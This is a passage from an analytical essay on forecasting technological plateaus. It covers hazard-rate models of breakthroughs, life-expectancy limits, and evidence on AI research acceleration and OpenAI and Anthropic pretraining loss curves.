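These figures give a rough idea of how far a shortage might move a plateau forecast. In the worked example from the first section, the chance of no breakthrough was 0.6 and the chance of a plateau was 0.52. Suppose the price of the scarce resource doubles. With Popp's elasticity, research grows by a factor of 2^0.35, about 1.27. If each unit of research has the same independent chance of success, the chance that all of it fails drops from 0.6 to 0.6^1.27, about 0.52. The chance of a plateau is then 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.52, about 0.46. With an elasticity of 1, as in the study that ITIF cites, research doubles, the chance of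 no breakthrough falls to 0.36, and the chance of a plateau falls to about 0.35.

Even a doubling of the price makes only a modest difference on Popp's figures, though it makes a larger one on the more optimistic estimate. Both calculations probably overstate how much a warning helps, because most patents cover improvements too small to remove a limit. They also assume that the price has already doubled, but a forecast of scarcity raises prices only if traders believe it and can profit by holding the resource for later.

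### Prophecies that defeat themselves

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) that a public prediction can change what it predicts, because it becomes part of the situation. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become ever more concentrated and workers ever poorer. Socialist preaching helped workers to organise, and their unions slowed the trend Marx had predicted. Later writers call such a prediction a self-defeating prophecy, and its effect on events makes it hard to score as a forecast.

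Merton also described the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in a 1948 essay of that name. A sound bank can fail because a rumour that it is failing makes depositors withdraw their money. This is a serious objection to the argument that warnings help to remove limits. A forecast of scarce nitrate makes a substitute look more valuable, but investors may stop funding a technology that is forecast to be nearly exhausted. Progress then levels off partly because people expected it to. Whether a warning makes a breakthrough more or less likely depends on where investors then put their money.

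### Leaving a technology before it fails

Engineers can also respond to an expected limit without a public warning or a rise in prices. In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant calls the cause of such a response a "presumptive anomaly", in which the existing technology still works but science suggests that it will fail under future conditions or that a very different technology would do much better.

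His main case is the jet engine. In the late 1920s, propeller aircraft were getting faster every year. But aerodynamic theory implied that a well-streamlined aircraft could fly close to the speed of sound, and that a propeller would lose efficiency at that speed because its tips would move faster than the aircraft. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany therefore worked on jets while propellers were still improving. Whittle applied for a patent in 1930, and an aircraft with one of von Ohain's engines flew in August 1939.

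Here the calculation of the limit guided the research. The red marks in the chip industry's roadmap served a similar purpose. Both cases support the view that people are more likely to find a way around a limit if they know about it. But any particular forecaster deserves less credit for this, because specialists often know about the limit before the public does, and some of them will already be working on it.

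### Where the argument stops

Research cannot remove every limit. Chipmakers had five years' warning from Borkar about power consumption and a strong commercial incentive to solve the problem, but clock speeds still levelled off.

The knowledge that a breakthrough needs may also not exist yet. Chemists tried to make ammonia from its elements for most of the nineteenth century, and fixed nitrogen was valuable throughout. They failed because they lacked a theory of how temperature and pressure affect the balance of a reaction. In 1900 Ostwald proposed combining heat, pressure and a catalyst, but Johnson reports that the ammonia Ostwald thought he had made came from nitrogen already in his iron. More money in 1850 would probably not have solved the problem. Popp likewise found that innovation depends on existing knowledge as well as prices.

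A warning may also lead to a breakthrough too late to prevent the plateau, if it gives less notice than the new technology needs. Crookes warned of a shortage 33 years ahead, and the Oppau factory opened 15 years after his warning. Hubbert warned of the 1970 American peak 14 years ahead, but shale oil did not reverse the decline until almost four decades after the peak. Ellis's warning about optical fibres gave eight years' notice, but new hardware can take much longer than that. Kryder described heat-assisted disk drives in 2002, and Seagate did not ship them in volume until about the end of 2024.

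## How likely it is that no breakthrough comes

A forecaster needs a probability that no breakthrough comes to turn a conditional plateau forecast into an unconditional one. The worked example used an assumed value of 0.6. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, which seems to rule out giving any such probability.

### Popper's argument

Popper set out the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against theories that claim to have found laws of history. It has two main premises:

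1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.

He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history.

Synthetic nitrogen and shale drilling support the first premise, but the premise is weaker over short periods. For example, next year's wheat harvest depends very little on what chemists learn this year.

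On the second premise, Popper pointed out that we cannot know today what we will only discover tomorrow. He also argued that no predictor, human or machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

Popper's argument shows that we cannot predict what a discovery will contain. A plateau forecast requires only an estimate of the chance that some discovery will remove the limit by a certain date. Insurers similarly estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Popper also accepted that economists could test theories by predicting what would happen under stated conditions. His argument therefore does not rule out the conditional part of a plateau forecast, which predicts what will happen if no breakthrough comes.

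The comparison with insurance is weak, however, because an insurer has records of thousands of similar houses, while breakthroughs are few and differ from one another. Popper warned in the same book against treating a trend as a law, because a trend that has lasted for centuries can change within a decade. The rate of breakthroughs is also a trend. Forecasters can estimate it from the past, but they need a reason to think it will continue.

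### A constant rate

The simplest model assumes a constant hazard rate, written λ, which is the chance per year that a breakthrough comes, given that none has come yet. Over a short time Δt, the chance of no breakthrough is 1 − λΔt. Multiplying these chances over a period of T years, and making the steps ever shorter, gives

P(none by T) = e^(−λT)

At λ = 0.1 a year, breakthroughs come once a decade on average. The probability of no breakthrough is then 0.61 over five years and 0.37 over ten.

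| Hazard rate per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

A forecaster who assumes a rate of 0.1 over five years would therefore get the worked example's 0.6. If the forecast runs for ten years instead, the chance of a plateau falls from 0.52 to 0.36. A forecaster can therefore expect a plateau over the next few years but not over the next decade, without changing their belief about the limit.

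### When a constant rate misleads

Forecasters rarely know the breakthrough rate λ. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15 per year. The chance of no breakthrough in twenty years is 0.37 at the lower rate and 0.05 at the higher one, which averages to 0.21. If the rate were known to be 0.1, the average of the two, the chance would be 0.14. Years without a breakthrough are evidence that the rate is low. After ten of them, the chance that the lower rate is correct rises from 50% to 73%, and the expected rate falls from 0.1 to about 0.077.

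The rate can also change. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard economic theory of innovation, in which advances arrive at random but more often when companies spend more on research. But it also cites estimates that research productivity halved about every thirteen years before language models recently boosted it. At that pace of decline, research effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year to keep the rate constant. *Science is getting harder* likewise argues that discoveries of a given size take more work than they used to, even though the number of papers has grown in step with the number of authors. If λ varies over time, the forecaster replaces λT in the formula with the sum of the yearly rates.

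A constant rate is also wrong for inventions that take a long time to develop, as heat-assisted disk drives did. If the condition requires a product on sale within five years, and every known candidate needs at least ten, the rate is close to zero now and will rise as the candidates mature.

### How often technologies jump

In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied the performance records of 14 technologies in four markets, including computer monitors, printers and data storage. They found long periods without improvement followed by sharp jumps. This contradicts a popular theory that performance follows a single S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the technology matures. Someone who saw one of these technologies stall and concluded that it had matured would often have been wrong.

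In 2012 Sood, Tellis and two colleagues turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. They compared it with eight other models on 25 technologies in six markets, and it predicted performance better than the traditional methods did. Rules that assume steady improvement, such as Moore's law, did not hold across markets. The studies support the view that a plateau can end, but many of the steps they counted were improvements within an existing technology. The rate of steps in these studies is therefore a rough upper bound on the rate of breakthroughs that remove a calculated limit.

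AI Impacts, a research group, looked for much larger jumps. In 2020 it reported on 37 technological trends and measured each jump by how many years of progress it equaled at the previous pace. Ten events clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress at once, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, and a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier materials did.

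The ten events are spread across 37 trends, some of which cover centuries, so the yearly rate is low. The sample also probably contains more discontinuities than a random set of technologies would, because the researchers were looking for them. A jump of this size is therefore unlikely in any given decade. However, a breakthrough worth much less than a century of progress can still make a plateau forecast wrong. Perpendicular recording was far smaller than that, and it broke a ceiling on disk capacity.

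### Why famous cases are a biased sample

The forecasts for oil and chips are well known because their outcomes were dramatic. People remember Hubbert's forecast partly because American oil production peaked when he said it might, and partly because shale drilling later reversed the decline. When a minor technology levels off as forecast and nobody replaces it, few people write about the forecast.

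The bias can be large. Suppose breakthroughs overturn 40 out of 100 plateau forecasts. If writers retell half of those 40 cases but only a tenth of the other 60, readers will hear about 20 overturned forecasts and six others. They will conclude that breakthroughs overturn 77% of such forecasts, nearly twice the true share. A fairer test would list the forecasts made in some field at some date, before anyone knew the outcomes, and follow all of them.

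Nobody seems to have estimated how often the no-breakthrough assumption holds for plateau forecasts in general. The best alternative is to look at a forecast that included the assumption explicitly from the start and whose subject has a long public record.

### Life expectancy

*In Search of Methuselah*, a 1990 paper by Jay Olshansky, Bruce Carnes and Christine Cassel, argued that life expectancy at birth was unlikely to exceed 85 years unless scientists found a way to slow ageing. They calculated that raising American life expectancy from 75 to 85 would require death rates to fall by 55% at every age.

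The figure is so high because, as a rule of thumb, an adult's yearly risk of dying doubles about every eight years. Halving the risk at every age therefore gives people the risk they would have had eight years earlier, which adds roughly eight years of life. Adding ten years requires cutting the risk by 58%, to 2^(−10/8), or 42%, of its old level. Each further eight years requires another halving.

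Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel disagreed in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002). They found that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen almost linearly since 1840, by about three months a year. Experts had repeatedly announced limits, and the record had passed them on average five years after publication. Olshansky's group had also doubted that people aged 50 would live another 35 years on average, but Oeppen and Vaupel reported that Japanese women passed that mark in 1996.

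The two sides disagree about what ordinary medicine can achieve. Under the rule of thumb, death rates must halve about every 33 years, or fall by 2% a year, for life expectancy to rise by a quarter of a year annually. Oeppen and Vaupel saw no reason for death rates to stop falling at this pace. Olshansky and colleagues thought the pace would not last without treatments for ageing, because each further reduction has to come from preventing deaths among older and frailer people.

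Since then the evidence has increasingly supported Olshansky. In 2024 he and three colleagues examined the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, along with Hong Kong and the United States, in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*. Life expectancy had risen by an average of six and a half years between 1990 and 2019, but the gains had slowed. Japanese women had a life expectancy of 84.6 years in 2000. At the old pace the record would have passed 90 by 2024, but Japanese women had reached 87.1. For both sexes combined, life expectancy was still about 84 in Japan, though it was just over 85 in Hong Kong.

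José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas reached a similar result in 2025 by following people by year of birth in 23 rich countries. For people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year. Using six forecasting methods, they forecast that this gain would be 37 to 52% smaller for people born between 1939 and 2000. More than half of the slowdown comes from death rates among children under five, which have little further to fall. This part of the slowdown would happen even if old age had no biological limit.

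No treatment is known to slow human ageing, so the forecast's condition has held so far and the forecast has been tested. It did well on life expectancy at birth and worse on life expectancy at 50. The forecast is also less precise than it looks, because researchers have no agreed measure of the speed of ageing and a judge might struggle to say when the condition had failed.

Even 34 years without a breakthrough only loosely constrain the hazard rate. At the 95% confidence level, they are consistent with any rate up to about 0.09 a year, and that upper rate would give a 59% chance of a breakthrough in the next ten years.

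### Counting breakthroughs in AI

Lu and colleagues count three major breakthroughs in AI in 14 years. AlexNet, an image-recognition program, began the deep learning era in 2012. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, followed in 2017, and large language models came after it. Because the 14 years start with AlexNet, it is fairer to count only the two later breakthroughs. That gives a rate of 0.14 a year, compared with 0.21 if all three are counted, and a 49% chance of no breakthrough in five years.

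With only two events, the 95% range for the rate is about 0.02 to 0.5 a year, so the chance of no breakthrough in five years could be anywhere from 92% to 8%. The count also depends on what qualifies as a breakthrough. Lu and colleagues do not list reasoning models separately, but Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures when these models arrived, mostly in programming and mathematics. Adding reasoning models brings the rate back up to 0.21 a year and lowers the five-year chance of no breakthrough to 34%.

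Another way to find breakthroughs is to measure how much each change contributed to progress. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms reduced the computing needed to train a language model to a given level by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by training small models, changing one component at a time and measuring how much computing each version needed to reach the same error. Most changes saved less than half of the computing. Together, all the changes they tested reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate savings.

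The large gains came from changes that help more as models get bigger. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, to Transformers. Transformers needed about an eighth as much computing as LSTMs to reach an easy target for prediction error, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold reduction. Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and amount of training text, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes about 2.6.

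The product of these gains is about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. The exact share is uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and the 352 is an extrapolation. The experiments also left out improvements in training data.

If the result is roughly right, a smooth trend in efficiency hides a few large jumps, and extending the trend assumes that another jump will come. The result also implies that the hazard rate depends on how much computing is available, because researchers who cannot afford large experiments may miss a method that helps only at large scale. AI forecasters often expect a plateau because they think electricity or chips will run short. Those who do should not use a breakthrough rate from years when computing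 budgets were growing about fourfold a year.

### Does success use up the next breakthrough?

Lu and colleagues argue that each breakthrough makes the next one harder to find, because researchers crowd into the winning approach and abandon the other ideas that might lead to a successor. They analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They measured how concentrated researchers' attention was using the Gini coefficient of keywords, which is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient had been flat for decades, but rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017. More than half of the 918,862 changes of field they recorded were moves into AI.

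They also counted the ideas in active use, treating each recurring noun as an idea. After each breakthrough, the number rose, levelled off and then fell. The fall was steeper after the Transformer than after AlexNet.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) supports part of this with a different measure. It finds that topics in computer science are becoming more alike as the field gathers around deep learning and generative AI, while physics and mathematics have hardly changed. It also shows that such measures can mislead, since removing 105 stock phrases eliminated much of an apparent narrowing in the health and life sciences.

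Neither study shows that breakthroughs have become rarer. Lu and colleagues measure the supply of ideas, and the three breakthroughs they name came roughly five years apart. Concentration on the current approach may even help for a while if the successor builds on it, as language models did on the Transformer. The argument justifies lowering the estimated rate of breakthroughs somewhat, especially for a paradigm shift away from language models, but the data don't show by how much.

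### AI systems as researchers

AI now does a growing share of AI research, which could push the rate the other way. The best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, whose staff spent eleven weeks inside the AI company Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that a score combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

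Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The result surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

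Progress can speed up without breakthroughs becoming more frequent. A laboratory can double its pace by running more experiments on methods it already has. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, August 2026) looked for changes in the pace of public discoveries. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply and mathematics had probably sped up, but seven long-running measures of algorithmic progress, including ones for the chess program Stockfish and the time needed to train a small language model, showed no clear change. The note suggests that companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret.

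Some of the mathematical results were important. The METR note lists Alpöge's 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the help of Anthropic's model Claude Fable. This old conjecture concerns when polynomial maps can be reversed, and Stephen Smale included it in his 1998 list of eighteen problems for the next century. AI can therefore contribute to major discoveries, at least where a computer can easily check the answer.

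New training methods are harder to check. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help most where testing is easy, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with new network designs. But a new network design produced 72% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. AI may therefore be speeding up ordinary improvements much more than the breakthroughs that plateau forecasts assume won't happen.

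### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

The hazard rate would rise much further if better AI kept speeding up the research that produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this would happen with computing and human labour held fixed. A 1% rise in the efficiency of AI algorithms affects the pace of new improvements in two ways. Past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find, and more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps with research. Progress accelerates by itself if the two effects together raise the pace by more than 1%; otherwise, the growth rate of efficiency falls over time.

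They apply the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, the basis for the score that METR used at Anthropic. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents launched, and they think this figure is rising. They also explain that an acceleration could stall if AI can't improve every necessary step of training. For example, if training has two equally expensive steps and AI can improve only one, making that step free would only halve the total cost.

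Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a factor of about 1.7. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. One method of extending benchmark results implies that the best AI can complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's own figure for real research work, which works out to about 12 minutes.

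This is good evidence that AI cannot yet replace a researcher. It is weaker evidence about breakthroughs, because a search for a new method doesn't need to succeed 80% of the time. If a laboratory can recognise a good result, one success in a thousand attempts may be enough, provided each attempt takes few resources. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, and he says that a breakthrough could change his conclusion.

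Attempts at a breakthrough also require computing. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled although growth in training computing did not speed up. That counts against the view that extra research labour barely helps without extra computing. Progress could still reach a limit at several times today's pace, or depend on discoveries that appear only at larger scales.

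The table applies these considerations to the hazard model, starting from a breakthrough rate of 0.14 a year, based on Lu and colleagues' count. It halves that rate in case narrower research makes breakthroughs rarer, and doubles it in case AI speeds up breakthroughs as much as METR thinks it speeds up gains in benchmark scores. The last column uses the chances of a plateau from the worked example, 0.8 without a breakthrough and 0.1 with one.

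| Assumption | Rate per year | No breakthrough in 5 years | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower research halves the rate | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Past rate continues | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| AI research doubles the rate | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The evidence for doubling is more direct than the evidence for halving, because METR measured a change in the pace of progress, while Lu and colleagues measured only what researchers write about. But METR's figure covers one company and about a year, and it doesn't count breakthroughs. A forecaster who gives the last row more weight than the first should expect AI progress to continue past a calculated limit more often than not, but leave at least a one-in-four chance that it levels off.

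## The forecast that AI pretraining would stop paying

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the prediction errors of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The error hardly changed for nearly three years, then fell steeply. People had been forecasting an end to the gains from pretraining since at least 2022. The figures support some of their claims and contradict the rest, because "pretraining has hit a wall" can mean several things.

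### One slogan, several claims

People often treated three claims about pretraining as one, but each can be true without the others. The loss claim is that a language model's pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, would stop falling. This loss is the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. The capability claim is that models would stop getting better at useful tasks, such as writing code. The new-method claim is that only a different method could restart progress, so it is a no-breakthrough condition.

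Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of deep learning, mainly made the capability claim. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a March 2022 essay in the magazine Nautilus, he argued that the measures that improved with scale did not capture genuine understanding, and that the field might already be close to diminishing returns. He also made the new-method claim, calling for hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, the explicit, rule-based operations of ordinary computer programs. He was more cautious about loss, warning that its steady fall with scale was only an observed pattern, like Moore's law, and might not last.

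In October 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, several of them at the research group Epoch AI, estimated that developers would use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. They made an explicitly conditional plateau forecast, writing that the growth of language models might then slow unless developers found new sources of data or learned to use data much more efficiently. In June 2024 they moved the estimated date to between 2026 and 2032, partly because filtered web pages had turned out to train models about as well as carefully chosen sources.

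The claims that got the most attention came at the end of 2024. In November The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At the NeurIPS conference in December, he called data the "fossil fuel of AI" and said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet.

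Sutskever expected AI to keep improving. He suggested several possible successors to pretraining, including training on computer-generated data and using more computing power when a model answers. He therefore made the loss claim and the new-method claim but rejected the capability claim. Anyone who heard only that pretraining was over could easily have missed that last point.

### How a shortage of text would slow pretraining

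The DeepMind researchers behind Chinchilla scaling fitted a formula in 2022 to the losses of more than 400 models:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. If D cannot grow, a bigger model shrinks only the middle term, and the loss approaches a floor set by the other two.

Long before that, further gains require much more text. Doubling the text cuts the last term by 18%, and halving the term takes about twelve times as much text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, while Villalobos and colleagues' central estimate of the usable stock of public text was 300 trillion. Training on that entire stock would reduce the last term from 0.084 to 0.036.

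A rough calculation reproduces their date. If training budgets grow fourfold a year and developers divide the growth evenly between bigger models and more text, the amount of text doubles every year. It would then grow twentyfold, from 15 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, in about 4.3 years, reaching that total in 2028. A stock of 1,000 trillion tokens, the top of their range, would add only 1.7 years, so a large error in the total changes the date only slightly, as with Hubbert's oil.

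Text has probably not run out yet. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, and the Chinchilla balance is about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 10²⁶ operations cover about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the estimated stock. With ten times as many tokens per parameter, the same budget would cover about 58 trillion, or 19%. These figures are only a rough guide, since laboratories rarely say what text they use and the best text may be scarcer than the total suggests.

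### What reasoning models changed

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. They showed that capability could improve substantially even when pretraining loss did not fall.

If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 90% of the time, it solves the whole problem 35% of the time. If further training teaches it to notice and fix half of its mistakes, it gets each step right 95% of the time and solves the whole problem 60% of the time. The model can improve this way without getting better at predicting the next word of an arbitrary document.

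Systems also do better when they spend more time on each answer. When testing o1, ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, pointed out that testers now had to compare how much computing each system used as well as the answers it produced.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark score on which METR's findings at Anthropic are based. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. In another analysis, Epoch AI sorted models by type and found growth of 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The length of software tasks that AI can complete, which METR measures separately, also began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024.

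The timing is less clear-cut than the slopes, because the fitted break in April 2024 comes five months before o1-preview and its date depends heavily on when a few strong models happened to come out. According to The Decoder, GPT-4 led the index for about a year until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Just before then, the best score would have looked like a plateau, although rivals were catching up.

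### OpenAI's loss data

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains log-perplexity with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Repeating this for every token, taking the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averaging gives

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

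where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives three tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 has a log-perplexity of (0.22 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3, or about 1.07. The badly predicted token contributes most of the error.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91, where lower is better. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct next token was therefore 37% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4. This difference compounds with each token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, GPT-4 assigned the actual text a probability about e⁸, or 3,000, times as high as GPT-3.5 did.

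The improvement then almost stopped. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 predicted the code little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2. An unreleased OpenAI model has an even lower loss.

In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on the method, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

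The earlier rate of 0.022 is largely due to the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025, the loss fell from about 0.91 to 0.902, or only about 0.004 a year. The table compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them.

| Model | Released | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
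| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Epoch's table gives o3 a slightly lower score, 147, which hardly affects the comparison. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The gain took eleven months, but at the pace before the acceleration, 8 points a year, it would have taken until early 2027.

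Pretraining was also still improving models, since GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o without being a reasoning model. But the gains were shrinking. GPT-4.5's loss was only about 0.034 below GPT-4's, while GPT-4's had been about 0.08 below GPT-3.5's. GPT-4.5 was the model that The Information had called Orion, so the leak about Orion was broadly right.

### Why the loss started falling again

One explanation is that OpenAI was working through a backlog. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter gw recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model of about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The commenter argues that OpenAI had by then failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Once it fixed the problems, it could apply the accumulated improvements and unused computing power in several large training runs a few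 months apart. On this account, nothing unusual happened to the pace of research. The commenter does not claim to be certain, but calls this the explanation to beat and criticizes METR's analysis for leaving it out.

To explain the fall, the backlog would have to account for a drop in loss of about 0.12, which is what a rate of 0.156 a year produces in the nine months after February 2026. Two years of progress at 0.022 a year would account for only 0.044 of that. The rest would have to come from the unused computing power, or from research that was moving faster than the released models showed. If OpenAI's models were simply late, however, the total fall can be spread over the whole period since GPT-4. The rate is then only about 0.035 a year, and most of the apparent sevenfold acceleration disappears.

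AI-assisted research could also explain the fall. The best evidence is still METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic nearly doubled from October 2025. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that this already meets Anthropic's own definition of dramatic acceleration. That definition requires progress to be twice as fast as the company's best sustained pace before AI helped much, with AI as a plausible cause. OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly only a few months after Anthropic's acceleration started. But METR measured the results of all of Anthropic's training, while the loss covers only pretraining at OpenAI, so the two speed-ups may have different causes.

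The philosopher Toby Ord raised the possibility that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out code is small. OpenAI also switched to a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for the change. If the new tokens hold 10% more text on average, a model with unchanged ability has a loss about 10% higher per token, or roughly 0.09 at this level. A real improvement in 2024 could then look like a flat line. A false fall in 2026 would require some change with the opposite effect, or later models trained on code much closer to the test sample.

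Evidence from Anthropic makes it unlikely that the faster fall in OpenAI's loss is purely an artefact. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss since the first Claude model in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic used different data and its own code, so readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. An unreleased Anthropic model from November shows a further sharp drop.

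A continuous decline at Anthropic also favours the backlog explanation for OpenAI, since a general limit on pretraining would have affected both companies. McCandlish's figure on training budgets suggests that Anthropic's gains came largely from better methods rather than enormous training runs. The figure doesn't show whether people or AI systems found those methods.

The explanations imply different results for 2027. If the backlog is the main cause, OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly as the backlog runs out. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, the fast decline should continue and appear at other laboratories that rely on similar tools. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, partly thanks to AI. For now, the backlog probably explains much of the change at OpenAI, while the contribution of AI-assisted research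 is unknown.

### Loss and capability sped up at different times

Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a change of trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. If lower loss makes models more capable, the steep fall in loss should have produced a rapid rise in capability in 2026. METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich examined this discrepancy in a note of 5 December 2026.

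Their explanation, as Techkoll reports it, is that models differ in how well they use output tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A model that uses them well can score higher on benchmarks without predicting text any better. Both indexes let models write a lot before answering, so scores depend on this skill as well as on the quality of the base model. OpenAI's models have relied on the two abilities in different proportions over time. Longer reasoning may have driven the index's rise through 2024 and 2025, and better pretraining may have accounted for more of it in 2026. METR says such notes are reviewed less thoroughly than its reports, and it presents this one as a possible explanation.

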